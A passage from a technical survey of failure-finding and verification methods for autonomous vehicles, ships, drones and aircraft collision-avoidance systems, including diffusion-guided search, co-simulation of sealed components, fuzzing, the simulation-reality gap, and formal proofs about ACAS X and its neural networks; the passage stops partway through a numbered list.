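Even a perfect model would have had a similar problem, because if the four directions are equally common, only about two in every 1,000 natural collisions involve a vehicle from the south. Those proportions show what usually goes wrong, but a tester looking for every fault needs more examples of the rare kinds. Separate models help only if the tester knows in advance how to divide the failures, which was easy for four roads but may be hard for an unfamiliar system.

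The separate models covered 43% to 90% of the true failures, compared with 24% to 48% for the cross-entropy method in the three directions where it found any. When the second vehicle came from the south, 21% of the runs the models generated ended in a collision, about 150,000 times the natural rate. Only 0.5% did when it came from the north, about six times the natural rate.

### Tilting a model towards failure

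DiFS learns a new distribution for each definition of failure. Khandait, Biswas and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion-Guided Search via Exponential Tilting (DIFFTILT)*, train a diffusion model once on ordinary runs and then tilt it towards whichever failure the tester wants to find:

p_β(z) = p(z) exp(βS(z)) / Z

Here z is a run, including its inputs and outputs, and p is the distribution the diffusion model has learned. S is a score that should be higher for runs closer to failure, β sets the strength of the tilt, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1.

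The proposal that made half the toy example's runs fail is a tilt of this kind. If S is the sum of the four pushes and β is 2, the tilt multiplies the normal distribution by exp(2x) for each push x, which moves its mean from 0 to 2. Khandait and colleagues show that the tilted distribution has the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original of all distributions with at least as high an average score.

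Tilting makes failures more common only if the average of exp(βS) is higher among failures than among safe runs. A black-box tester doesn't know the right score, so DIFFTILT trains a second neural network to predict it from the runs simulated so far. The diffusion model uses the predicted score to guide each denoising step as it generates several candidates, and DIFFTILT selects one to simulate. If the simulated run doesn't fail, DIFFTILT uses its result to improve the score network for the next attempt.

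A generated run contains both inputs and predicted outputs. The predictions may be wrong, as with a surrogate, so DIFFTILT sends only the inputs to the real simulator and counts a failure only if it occurs there. Khandait and colleagues warn that a strong tilt pushes the search towards runs where the model is least accurate.

They compared DIFFTILT with FReaK, one of the surrogate methods from the falsification competition, on two of the competition's models. FReaK was clearly better on the automatic transmission, where it broke all ten requirements in every trial, while DIFFTILT never broke three of them. Two of those three concern gears, and their scores are flat, so the search has no direction to follow. On the line of five cars, DIFFTILT broke the requirement that all neighbouring cars stay more than 7.5 apart in 10 to 18 simulations, compared with 110.5 for FReaK. But it broke another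 requirement with nested time limits in at most three of ten trials, while FReaK broke it in all ten.

These counts leave out the 4,000 example runs used to train the diffusion model. If each run takes one simulation, saving about 95 simulations per requirement would make up for them only after about 40 requirements. With 500 training runs instead, DIFFTILT broke the 7.5 requirement in only five or six of ten trials.

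DIFFTILT also succeeded in every trial of six tractor-trailer tasks, while FReaK succeeded in between one and ten of the ten trials per task. In these tasks, "failure" means reaching a goal position, so they test the search rather than vehicle safety. DIFFTILT also had a more informative score to guide its search.

### Using a related system to choose tests

When each test uses a physical robot or a slow simulator, even a few hundred tests may be too many. In *Coverage Aware Active Evaluation for Failure Discovery with Paired Systems*, Parashar, Luo and colleagues (2026) use a related system that is easier to test, called the proxy, to decide which tests to run on the target system.

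Their method trains a neural network on the target results so far to predict how severe a failure would be. For each candidate test, it averages the predictions for n similar scenarios and then adjusts the average using the proxy:

adjusted severity = average prediction + β × (proxy average on k other similar scenarios − proxy average on the n scenarios)

Here β depends on how closely the proxy's results and the predictions vary together. If the average prediction is 0.5, the two proxy averages are 0.6 and 0.4, and β is 0.5, the adjusted severity is 0.6. If the proxy and the predictions are unrelated, β is zero and the proxy has no effect.

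To find different kinds of failure, the method groups past tests into clusters and favours candidates that lie far from every cluster or between clusters. It keeps those with high adjusted severity, then selects a varied batch to run on the target.

How much the proxy helps depends on how well it matches the target. One experiment tested vehicle detection in real road images, using synthetic copies of the same scenes as the proxy. The correlation was about 0.5, and 24% of the selected tests revealed failures, compared with 14% to 17% without the proxy. In an experiment with recorded driving scenarios from nuPlan, the correlation was only about 0.15. The method found failures in 32% of tests, compared with 21% to 23% for random selection. When Parashar and colleagues removed the proxy, the rate rose slightly to 35%. The proxy's only benefit in this experiment was a slightly wider spread of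 failures.

On the road images, looking for variety also meant that fewer tests found failures. Dropping the parts of the method that favour variety raised the share of tests that found failures from 24% to 32%. But the failures were less spread out, and the share of tests that found severe ones fell from 3% to 1%.

Parashar and colleagues also tested a real four-legged robot, using a simulation as the proxy. The robot had to follow commands for its forward, sideways and turning speeds, and a large average error counted as a failure. Of 30 tests on the robot, a fifth produced the most severe kind of failure, while an earlier method that also combines simulated and real tests found none. However, some of the failures occurred because fast commands took the robot to the cardboard boxes around the edge of the test area, where its obstacle avoidance stopped it. Stopping was arguably right, but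 it counted as a failure to follow the command.

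## Ships and drones: sealed components and the gap between simulation and reality

The testers of the four-legged robot could run both the simulation and the machine. Someone assessing a ship often has only a simulation whose parts may come from several companies that keep their designs secret.

Sitorus and colleagues, who work at a Norwegian university, the research institute SINTEF and the ship certification company DNV, explain why a supplier would take part. A ship's propulsion, steering, power management and collision avoidance may come from different makers. Testing each part separately reveals little about the whole ship, because parts that each work correctly can still fail when they interact, so the parts have to be run together. A supplier can allow this without sharing its source code by providing a compiled program, whose machine code hides the algorithm.

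Such a program usually comes as a functional mock-up unit. The Modelica Association's *Functional Mock-up Interface Specification* defines this as a ZIP archive that contains the program, as compiled code, source code or both, and a file listing the variables it exposes. More than 230 software tools support the format. The association's *FMI Profiles*, a guide to the format's optional features, notes that source code can run on more kinds of computer than compiled code but may need obfuscation to protect trade secrets.

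### Co-simulation

Co-simulation runs separate components as one simulation. A coordinating program, called the orchestrator, repeats three steps:

1. Read the outputs of every component.
2. Copy each output to the inputs connected to it.
3. Tell every component to advance by a set amount of time.

The second step is u = Ly, where y is the list of all outputs, u is the list of all inputs and L is a matrix of zeros and ones that records which outputs feed which inputs. One pass through the loop is the transition function, even if nobody can read the whole state.

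Components exchange values only at these moments and may work with old values in between. If two ships approach head-on, each at 6 knots, the distance between them shrinks by about 6 metres every second. With a one-second step, a collision-avoidance component may therefore use a distance that is about 6 metres too large. This hardly matters for ships, but with faster vehicles or longer steps the error could create a near miss or hide one.

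The maritime study uses libcosim, an open-source orchestrator. Each component can have its own time step, provided that step is a multiple of the orchestrator's basic step, according to the Open Simulation Platform's *libcosim and libcosimc on GitHub*.

### What the assessor can set, observe and restore

In the maritime study, the "own ship" carries the collision-avoidance component under test. Two other vessels, the target ships, have no collision avoidance and follow routes chosen by the search.

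- The search can set each target ship's next waypoint by choosing a change of course of up to 30 degrees and a distance. It can do this up to five times per ship. It doesn't control the wind or the current.
- It can observe the own ship's position, heading, speed and distance from its route, along with the throttle and rudder commands. It also receives each target ship's speed and relative position. The component's internal risk scores are not among the observations, nor is its choice of which ship to avoid.
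- It can restore only the beginning of an encounter.

The format also lets a component offer functions that save and restore its complete internal state, but these are optional. The Modelica Association requires them in four of the guide's seven recommended feature sets, but not in the set for basic co-simulation.

When *Reconciling Interoperability with Efficient Verification and Validation within Open Source Simulation Environments* appeared, only some commercial software could save a simulation's state and restore it later. Suppose a tester wants to try 100 different endings to an hour-long encounter whose first 50 minutes are always the same. Starting from the beginning each time takes 6,000 simulated minutes, while saving the state at minute 50 and restoring it for each ending takes 1,050. The saved state has to include every component, so if even one component can't be saved and restored,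 the tester has to replay each run from the start, as with the seed-driven binary of ACAS X.

### Collisions between simulated ships

A DNV program generated 100 encounters in which the own ship travels at 6 knots and is due to meet the other ships after 40 to 60 minutes. The requirement is that the own ship doesn't collide with either of them. (The search also earns full marks for keeping the own ship far off its route for too long, but the published results count only collisions.)

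The search method is a form of adaptive stress testing (AST). It trains a neural network with memory, because a single observation may not reveal what the hidden component is doing. The reward favours courses that would intercept the own ship and penalises abrupt changes of direction. The search doesn't use a disturbance model based on real traffic, so the collisions it finds are not "most likely" in the sense used for aircraft.

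Training took about five days on 64 processor cores and covered 10 million waypoint decisions, or more than a million encounters. The trained network caused a collision in 68 of the 100 encounters. In some of the others, the target ships were too slow or too far away to reach the own ship.

Over five training runs, the network with a memory averaged 66.8 collisions and a similar one without it averaged 65.2. Sitorus and colleagues credit the memory with improving the search, but this difference is well within the variation between runs. The network with a memory did give more consistent results.

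The 68 collisions are weak evidence about real ships. The researchers wrote the collision-avoidance component themselves and knew its weakness, that it responds to only one ship at a time. The target ships steer towards the own ship and never give way. Training used the same 100 encounters. The study also did not compare the results with randomly chosen routes, so it is unclear how many of the collisions needed a search to find.

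The most useful result for an assessor came from changing the component. The original version avoids a collision by turning to starboard (right). When the researchers replaced it with one that turns to port (left), the same trained network caused only 19 collisions. After another 10 million training steps against a mixture of both versions, the network caused 55 collisions against either version.

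An assessor who had reused the old search on the new component would have seen collisions fall by almost three quarters, mostly because the search had learned to exploit a different system. The assessor might have mistaken this fall for a large gain in safety. A search needs retraining after each update before anyone compares the results.

### Drones that ignore their operators

A drone study included physical tests, which the ship study did not. In *Uncovering Failures in Cyber-Physical System State Transitions*, Chambers, Russell Bernal and colleagues (2026) tested Drone Response, a search-and-rescue system that their own research group develops.

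Two layers of software control each drone. The mission software moves through states such as takeoff, hovering and landing, while the autopilot, PX4, has its own flight modes. A human operator can also change the mode by remote control. Each layer may work correctly alone but mishandle a change made by the other layer or the operator.

To find such faults, the researchers built SaFUZZ, a fuzzer, which is a program that tests software with large numbers of varied inputs. Each test flies a mission in simulation until the drone reaches a chosen state. SaFUZZ then waits for a random delay and sends a command, such as a request for manual control. It varies three things:

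- the timing of the command
- the operator's action, such as taking control, landing or returning to the launch point
- the environment, including wind, GPS noise, compass interference and a geofence (a virtual boundary that triggers a warning, a return or a landing).

SaFUZZ samples from three test plans written by people who know the system, with no score to guide the tests towards failure. A decision tree then classifies each result as a pass, a failure or an invalid test. This approach needs access to the drone's current state and mode, so an outside assessor could use it only if the maker exposed them.

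In 248 hours, SaFUZZ ran 11,160 tests, of which 77 failed. The researchers sorted the failures into 11 types. Seven were faults in how the system handled changes of state or mode, and one was a fault in PX4. The other three were mistakes in the decision tree, which didn't reflect that PX4 treats two of its modes as the same.

One of the faults depended on timing. During takeoff, the drone ignored a request for manual control in all 20 runs when the request came within a second. It ignored 65% of requests that came after one to five seconds and none that came later. This happened because takeoff begins in one autopilot mode and then switches to another, and the request worked only after the switch, which the team had not known.

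To compare SaFUZZ with ordinary testing, the researchers ran it on a January 2024 version of the software and then checked which faults the developers had found in the following 18 months. The developers had found only one of the eight real faults, despite thousands of hours of simulation and hundreds of real flights. The comparison relied on the project's issue list, the lead architect's memory and code changes that mentioned a state or mode by name, so it could have missed a fault that somebody fixed without describing it.

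### Which failures happened on the real drone

Chambers and colleagues tried to reproduce six of the eight faults on a real six-rotor drone, and four of them occurred.

| Fault in simulation | Result on the real drone |
|---|---|
| Ignores a command to land while hovering | Reproduced: it began to land, then flew to the next waypoint |
| Ignores a request for manual control during takeoff | Reproduced |
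| Switches rapidly between modes when the mission software resumes control during landing | Reproduced: it nearly crashed and the pilot had to intervene |
| Ignores a command to return during takeoff | Reproduced |
| Delays manual control after crossing a geofence that triggers a return | Not reproduced |
| Ignores a request for manual control after a geofence warning | Not reproduced: it responded immediately |

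The researchers left out a fault caused by GPS noise because they couldn't easily control the noise outdoors, and they left out the PX4 fault because testing it might have caused a crash. The PX4 case suggests that the most dangerous failures are often the hardest to confirm.

Agreement on four of six faults is too little data to estimate a reliable rate. Even if the six were a random sample, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 22% to 96%. The researchers attribute both mismatches to the simulator's geofence. This is plausible, since the real geofence also behaved inconsistently and often triggered early. But the study reports only one outcome per fault, and some faults depend on timing. A single flight has a 35% chance of missing a fault that occurs in 65% of runs.

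### False alarms and false confidence

A survey of road-vehicle testing, *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (2026), distinguishes two ways a simulator can mislead engineers. A false alarm is a simulated failure that doesn't happen in reality, so engineers waste time on a fault in the simulator. False confidence arises when the simulator doesn't reproduce failures that the real system has. The two geofence mismatches look like false alarms. The three decision-tree mistakes are a separate problem, because the simulated drone behaved correctly but the test result was wrong.

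In the toy example, suppose the real system fails when its four pushes add up to 8 or more, but the simulated one fails at 7. About 86% of simulated failures are then false alarms. These include the most likely failure, four pushes of 1.75, because it lies exactly on the simulator's failure boundary. A search for the most likely failure is therefore especially prone to false alarms when the simulated system fails slightly too easily.

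If the simulator instead reports a failure only at 9, every simulated failure is real, but the simulator misses 89% of real failures, so the estimated failure probability is about a ninth of the true value.

As with a surrogate, failures that the simulator misses are harder to detect than false alarms, because there is no failing run to repeat on the real system. To find them, the tester has to recreate known accidents in the simulator or repeat some of the passing simulated runs on the real system.

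*A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2025) compared real driving with three substitutes: pure simulation, simulation with a physical vehicle in the loop, and mixed reality, which combines a real vehicle and its sensors with virtual elements. Mixed reality reproduced real failures better than the other two substitutes on every measure, which suggests that much of the gap between simulation and reality comes from the sensors.

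Practitioners at several companies, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), similarly judge a simulator by whether it is good enough for a particular purpose. A simulator that is adequate for testing how a car plans its route may be unsuitable for testing its perception, because lighting, shadows and reflections are hard to reproduce. Newer techniques such as 3D Gaussian splatting, which builds a scene from photographs, still don't reproduce materials and reflections well.

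### What carmakers use

Song, Nouri and colleagues (2026), in *From Research to Practice*, asked 21 practitioners at one carmaker to judge research on testing automated driving. Four practitioners proposed 12 open questions, and five then rated them. The question of how to establish that a simulation is credible scored 4.2 out of 5. Only two questions scored higher, both about end-to-end systems, in which a neural network handles the whole task from sensor input to driving.

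The researchers then presented 17 papers on end-to-end systems. One estimates failure probabilities with subset simulation, a form of multilevel splitting, and the company already uses similar methods. The practitioners valued a method that calculates the hardest situations a car could still handle safely, because these reveal weaknesses without producing unavoidable collisions. Another proposal puts a misleading pattern on a pedestrian's clothes. The practitioners had seen real cases in which clothing colours caused a system to miss a pedestrian, so this proposal is less artificial than it sounds.

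They were more doubtful about two reinforcement-learning methods that search for a violation of any requirement, because the resulting scenarios may be unrealistic. The same objection applies to much of the work on adversarial traffic.

Other obstacles are more practical. Even simple scenarios have many variables, which makes them hard to search. Several methods chain many tools that don't fit the company's existing software. Many of its scenarios are recordings of real drives, which its current systems can't freely modify, so a search has no variables to change.

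Sixteen of the 17 papers were about generating dangerous scenarios, and only one was about deciding when testing is complete. The practitioners still lacked a way to set a coverage target or to relate coverage to safety. This is one company's view, and the restriction to end-to-end systems excluded much of the research on black-box testing. Still, the imbalance is consistent with the wider field, which has many more methods for finding failures than for deciding when to stop testing.

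### What an outside assessor can conclude

A failure found with a sealed component shows that the component, as supplied, fails in that simulation. The maker can then replay the run and look inside the component for the cause. If the simulator's accuracy is in doubt, the next step is a physical test, where one is safe.

Finding no failure is much weaker evidence than finding one. A regulator should not accept Sitorus and colleagues' rule that a system can be "deemed safe if no failure is found during a finite exploration", because their own search became far less effective after a change from starboard to port. An assessor can still bound the failure rate with independent random runs, even for a sealed component, but the bound holds only for the simulator and disturbance model used.

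With co-simulation, the assessor can test how much the results depend on the simulator by keeping the maker's component and replacing the models of the hull, wind or traffic with independent ones. If the results change substantially, they depend on the models as well as the component. Similar results are reassuring but not conclusive, because both sets of models may leave out the same thing.

The assessor also needs to know that the supplied component is the one in service. *In the Driver's Seat* describes companies that compress their neural networks to fit the vehicle's hardware and then repeat the simulation tests, because compression can change how a network behaves. Sealing a file doesn't prove that it matches the software on board, so a regulator would probably need the right to take a copy from a production vehicle or ship.

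Physical checks should include some randomly chosen runs that passed in simulation. If 59 such runs also pass on the real system, the assessor can say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of simulated passes would fail in reality. A sample of this size would expose a badly wrong simulator, but it is far too small to confirm a failure rate of one in a million.

Sealing a component also rules out some efficient tests. Sayom and Garcia (2025), in *Property-Guided Cyber-Physical Reduction and Surrogation for Safety Analysis in Robotic Vehicles*, studied a simulated drone that should release a parachute whenever its battery runs low in flight. A faulty check blocked the release outside a certain range of altitudes. They cut the controller and the physics down to the parts that affect the parachute, so finding the flaw took much less effort. This reduction requires access to the control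 logic. An assessor without it would have to try a low battery at many altitudes, or ask the maker to do the analysis and supply the reduced model.

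## Proofs about aircraft collision avoidance: what formal verification adds

An assessor who can read a system's equations can sometimes prove that a failure is impossible. Suppose each of the four pushes in the toy example can be at most 1.5. The final position is the sum of the pushes, so it can't exceed 6. A run fails only at 8 or more, so no possible run can fail.

A tester who can only call the transition function can't prove that the system never fails. A million safe random runs would put an upper limit on the failure rate, but they wouldn't show that it is zero. The function's real rule might be "add the push, unless it lies between 1.23456789 and 1.23456790, in which case jump to 100". A million random runs would very probably look the same with or without that exception.

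If the pushes follow a normal distribution, they have no maximum, so a failure is always possible and the useful question is how probable it is. The equation also gave us this probability exactly, 3.2 in 100,000, without a single run. For neural networks, *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* (2026) calculates a lower and an upper bound on the probability that a network violates a property. The gap between the bounds is the probability of the inputs for which the method could not determine whether the network violates the property.

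### Calculating every reachable state

Reachability analysis is one of the main methods of formal verification. *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) defines the reachable states at a given moment as all the states the system can be in then, starting from any allowed initial state. If no state reachable up to some time limit is unsafe, the system is safe until that limit.

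Each step of the analysis advances a set of states instead of a single state. The toy's position starts at 0 and each push is between −1.5 and 1.5, so the position lies within ±1.5 after one step, ±3 after two, ±4.5 after three, and ±6 after four.

In realistic systems these sets soon have complicated shapes, so most tools replace them with simpler, slightly larger ones. A proof that the larger set is safe also covers the true one. But the extra states can make a safe system look unsafe. Suppose a controller halves the toy's position at each step before the push arrives:

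s′ = s − s/2 + x

The position can never exceed 3. A crude analysis, however, might bound s and s/2 separately, as if they were unrelated. Its upper limits for the first four steps would be 1.5, 3.75, 7.1 and 12.2, so it could not rule out a failure at the fourth step. Better tools track such relationships but require more computation.

The ARCH competition, whose falsification results we saw for the automatic transmission, also has categories for proof. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre Dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) compares six tools on seven nonlinear problems, two of which include sudden switches. The proceedings, EasyChair's *ARCH26* (2026), also list two tools that solved eight linear problems and four that handled 12 problems with neural networks or other learned components. A new benchmark set for more general temporal requirements ranges from models with two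 state variables to a vehicle drivetrain with ten.

Ten variables are enough to describe the motion of two aircraft, but far too few for a simulator with cameras, weather and a complete driving system. Nonlinearity also matters, since a linear system with many variables can be easier to analyse than a strongly nonlinear one with three. Still, these models are much smaller than those black-box testers routinely run.

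### Safe regions for ACAS X

The collision-avoidance system ACAS X is harder to analyse than the motion of the aircraft because its advice comes from a table that divides a five-dimensional space into 29,212,664 regions. The system interpolates between the stored values. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, judged a direct proof intractable. They worked out where each advisory would be safe, proved that result, and compared it with the advice in the table.

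Their model is a hybrid system, with discrete advisories and continuous flight. It makes several assumptions:

- The horizontal velocity of one aircraft relative to the other is constant.
- The other aircraft, called the intruder, also keeps a constant vertical speed.
- The pilot who receives the advisory obeys it, with a vertical acceleration of at least a set amount, usually a quarter of gravity.

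Suppose the advisory is to climb at a speed of at least v. The aircraft starts with vertical speed v₀ and accelerates at a. If the pilot reacts at once and does the minimum that the advisory requires, the height gained after t seconds is

H(t) = v₀t + ½at² until the aircraft reaches speed v, and vt − (v − v₀)²/2a after that.

Any other way of obeying the advisory takes the aircraft at least as high. A level intruder at horizontal distance r and relative height h is therefore safe if, at every moment t, at least one of two conditions holds:

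- |r − ct| > 500 feet, where c is the closing speed
- h < H(t) − 100 feet.

For example, suppose two aircraft are flying level towards each other at the same altitude, closing at 800 feet per second, when one pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft needs 5.6 seconds to gain 100 feet. The advisory is safe if the aircraft are still more than 500 feet apart at that point, so they must start more than about 4,950 feet apart.

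The proof uses a logic in which the formula p → [α]q means that every run of the program α from a state satisfying p ends in a state satisfying q. In this proof, p includes the safe-region condition, α alternates between advisories and flight any number of times, and q is the absence of a near mid-air collision. Jeannin and colleagues proved the formula with KeYmaera, a theorem prover for hybrid systems. Because α allows repeated advisories, the result also covers encounters in which the advisory changes, provided each new advisory meets the safe-region condition when the system issues it.

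A second theorem allows for a delay before the pilot responds, during which the pilot may accelerate up or down within a limit, typically half the acceleration of gravity. In the example above, if the pilot flies level for five seconds before climbing, the aircraft must start about 8,950 feet apart. If the pilot might accelerate downwards at that limit for all five seconds, the distance rises to about 36,000 feet, or 45 seconds of flight. ACAS X typically issues its advice 20 to 40 seconds before a potential collision, so this advisory would usually come too late to count as safe. The theorem has to cover this case because its assumptions allow it, although pilots hardly ever behave this way.

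### Comparing the regions with the table

Jeannin and colleagues compared a July 2014 version of the table with the regions for an immediate response. They examined 4,461,600 head-on states in which ACAS X had not yet issued an advisory. In 44,306 of them, about 1%, the table's choice did not meet the safety condition. A different advisory would have met it in 32,782 of these states, but in the other 11,524 the intruder was already too close for any advisory to do so.

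In one of these, the intruder is 4,000 feet away and 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet per minute. The aircraft with ACAS X is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and the two approach each other horizontally at 200 feet per second. Without an advisory, they would cross in altitude while still almost 2,000 feet apart, then pass about 560 feet apart vertically. But ACAS X issues an advisory not to climb. If the pilot levels off with an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, the aircraft gains only about 70 more feet, and the intruder descends to within about 30 feet of its altitude as they pass.

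A later advisory might still prevent this near collision. ACAS X deliberately delays disruptive instructions, so a first advisory that fails the condition isn't necessarily a fault. To distinguish such cases from faults, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, the longer article by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, adds a weaker condition, which an advisory meets if one further advisory could still keep the aircraft apart.

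They then checked a newer version of the table at all 648 billion stored points, which took about eight days on a cluster with 480 processor cores. At about 15 billion points, the table's advisory failed the original condition even though another advisory would have met it. For the weaker condition, the same was true at between 32 million and 899 million points, depending on how slowly and how sharply the pilot was assumed to respond. Failures of the weaker condition are much more worrying, because later advisories may be unable to correct the first one.

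Not all of these points are failures. Jeannin and colleagues proved that the conditions are sufficient for safety, but not that they are necessary, and they describe advisories that fail the conditions without leading to a collision. The comparison also covers only the stored points, and the aircraft will almost always be between them. Jeannin and colleagues therefore call the comparison a thorough test of the table, "but not a verification". Nobody has used the theorem about safe regions to prove that ACAS X always stays inside them.

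The ACAS X developers had already found the do-not-climb problem by simulation. Adaptive stress testing also found individual encounters where the advice made the situation worse. The proof adds a condition that engineers can apply to every stored state in any later version of the table.

### Checking the neural networks of ACAS Xu

ACAS Xu is the version for unmanned aircraft, and it advises turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table takes more than 2 gigabytes, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. As an experiment, its developers replaced the table with 45 small neural networks totaling less than 3 megabytes. The system chooses a network based on the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft reach the same altitude. Each network takes five inputs: the distance to the intruder, two angles and the two speeds. It returns a score for "clear of conflict" (no turn needed)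 and for weak and strong turns in each direction, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) checked ten properties of these networks. Each network has 300 ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers unchanged and replace negative ones with zero. If we knew which units were positive, the network would be a set of linear equations, which standard software solves quickly. But 300 units with two cases each give 2³⁰⁰ combinations, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

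Reluplex, their algorithm, puts off these choices for as long as possible. It looks for an input that violates the property:

1. Treat each unit's input and output as separate variables, and find values that satisfy the linear equations.
2. If a unit's output doesn't match its input, adjust one of them and repair the other equations.
3. If the same unit has needed five repairs, split the problem into two cases, one where its input is positive and one where it is negative.
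4. Use the known limits on each variable to work out limits on the others. If a unit's input must be positive, or must be negative, it needs no split.
5. Stop when every unit is consistent, which gives a counterexample, or when every case leads to a contradiction, which proves the property.

A tiny network shows why this saves work. It adds the outputs of two units, one that receives the input x and one that receives −x. If x lies between 0 and 1, the fourth step immediately shows that the first unit outputs x and the second outputs zero, which leaves one case instead of four. In the ACAS Xu networks, splitting about 10% of the units often settled all the rest.

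The table shows six of the ten properties. The times cover only the networks for which Reluplex reached an answer.

| Property | Networks | Result | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intruder distant and much slower: the "clear of conflict" score stays below a limit | 45 | proved for 41, no answer for 4 | 110 |
| Same situation: "clear of conflict" is never the worst choice | 36 | proved for 1, violated by 35 | 23 |
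| Intruder straight ahead and approaching: "clear of conflict" is never the best choice | 42 | proved for all | 8 |
| Intruder near and approaching from the left: "strong right" is best | 1 | proved | 5 |
| Large vertical separation: never a strong turn | 1 | no answer | none |
| Large vertical separation after "weak left": "weak left" or "clear of conflict" is best | 1 | violated | 11 |

The last counterexample confirmed a disagreement between the network and the table that simulations had also shown, and Katz and colleagues expected retraining to remove it. The 35 violations in the second row turned out to be acceptable because the networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so the property itself was wrong.

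Properties are also easy to misstate, and a correct proof of a misstated property is worth little. *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks via Efficient Probabilistic Hull Generation* uses the same second property as a benchmark, but describes it as requiring that "clear of conflict" is never the *best* choice. That would forbid the sensible answer when the intruder is distant and slow.

### Faster tools and larger networks

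Katz and colleagues prove that checking such properties is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network on it, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Tools have still improved a great deal. In Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the ACAS Xu networks are among the smallest benchmarks, with about 13,000 parameters each. The competition's rules limit each benchmark to six hours in total, whereas Reluplex needed 110 hours for one property.

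Another benchmark uses an image classifier with 138 million parameters. In 2020, Corso and colleagues gave networks with millions of parameters as an example of systems too large for such proofs, so size alone is a weaker objection than it was. But the properties are narrow. Each concerns whether slight changes to certain pixels in one given image, from a single pixel up to all of them, can change its classification. A proof for that image doesn't establish that the network will recognise the same object in a new photograph. Ladner and colleagues still call neural network verification an open problem.

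Verification tools can also make mistakes. A proof usually treats numbers as exact, but computers round them, and Katz and colleagues acknowledge that rounding meant Reluplex could not guarantee its answers. Earlier verification competitions accepted counterexamples that missed the stated limits by a tiny amount, so two tools could give opposite answers and both count as correct. Since 2026, a counterexample has to meet the limits exactly before the organisers use it to reject another tool's proof. They deduct 150 points for a wrong answer and award 10 for a right one.

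### From correct advice to safe flight

The third property in the table is much less reassuring than it sounds because of its exact conditions. The intruder must be between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away, and the aircraft must be approaching each other at 1,940 feet per second or more, so they are less than a second from meeting. A strong turn of 3 degrees per second would move the aircraft sideways by only about 20 feet in that time. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, a near collision is already certain, even though the network gives the right advice.

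To prove that the aircraft stay apart, one has to follow the whole loop, in which the network advises, the aircraft turns and the network advises again. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, did this by working backwards from collisions. They assumed perfect sensors, instant obedience and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed. They also changed the controller slightly, by rounding positions, speeds and headings before passing them to the network. The method has four steps:

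1. Divide all possible near collisions into small cells.
2. For each cell and advisory, use the aircraft's equations of motion to calculate every state one second earlier that leads there.
3. Run the network on each rounded version of those states, and discard the ones where it would have given different advice.
4. Repeat until no states remain, which proves the cell unreachable, or until the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where encounters begin.

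Bak and Tran therefore trace each collision back to a legitimate beginning, which the backward search for adaptive cruise control usually did not.

They divided the near collisions into 1,267,200 cells and usually found an unsafe encounter in less than a minute. The collisions still happened when they replayed the encounters on the original networks without rounding. In one encounter, a faster intruder comes up from behind. The slower aircraft is already moving out of the way, but the system turns it back into the intruder's path.

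They then limited the speed of the aircraft with ACAS Xu to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, and proved that the rounded system is safe in this range by checking 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes. They found another collision just below this range, at 964 feet per second. The proof applies only to the rounded system, and it checks for collisions only once per second.

For comparison, they ran batches of 1.5 million random simulations over the full range of conditions. When the aircraft started at the same altitude, a batch contained 17 collisions on average. When they started at different altitudes, the average was 0.07, so about 93% of batches would contain none. A tester with a collision-free batch could correctly conclude that fewer than about 2 encounters in a million end in a collision, but would still have missed a real fault in the system.

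This result is strong evidence against random simulation but weaker evidence against black-box testing in general, because Bak and Tran did not try a directed search such as adaptive stress testing. A directed search might well have found some of the same collisions, though it could not have produced the proof for fast aircraft.

### What a proof needs, and what it covers

Each call to the transition function returns the next state for one state and one disturbance. A proof needs a description of the transitions that holds for every state and disturbance it covers, such as an equation or a bound. A compiled program contains such a description in principle, but it may be too large to analyse, as the ACAS X table was. A proof also needs the set of possible starting states, limits on the disturbances and an exact statement of the property to be proved.

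The conclusion holds for the model but may not hold for the aircraft. Jeannin and colleagues assumed that the intruder flies straight, so their theorem does not cover an intruder that turns or starts to climb. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) partly removes this limitation by treating the encounter as a game between two pilots who decide independently. The intruder can change its vertical speed or, in one model, its direction.

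Jeannin and colleagues proved that every way of obeying a safe advisory avoids a near collision. Cleaveland and colleagues proved that the pilot always has some manoeuvre that avoids one, whatever the intruder does within a limit on its acceleration, but the pilot still has to choose that manoeuvre. The limit is necessary because no strategy can guarantee escape from an aircraft that is more manoeuvrable in every way.

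Black-box tests depend on a model too, because every run takes place in a simulator. The ACAS X stress tests assumed perfect sensors and pilots who follow the system's advisories, as most of the proofs do.

A simulator can run the actual software and include curved flight, wind or a camera without anyone having to reason about them. A proof usually requires a simpler model, but its assumptions are written down, so a reader can question each one. In a large simulator, the assumptions may be scattered through thousands of lines of code. I therefore expect proofs to be most useful for a small, well-understood part of a system, with tests of the complete system to check the assumptions and catch coding errors like the one in the cruise-control study.

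### Learning a model that can be checked

When there is no model to analyse, a tester can try to learn one. Black-box checking, which dates from around 2000, learns an automaton from runs of the system and then applies formal verification to the automaton. *Efficient Black-Box Checking via Model Checking with Strengthened Specifications* (2021) describes the procedure for cyber-physical systems. The tester first reduces the inputs and outputs to a few values, for example "throttle open or closed" and "speed above or below 120". The procedure then repeats four steps:

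1. Run the system on chosen input sequences. Group together sequences after which it seems to behave the same way, and make each group a state of the automaton.
2. Examine every path through the automaton for a violation of the requirement. This is called model checking.
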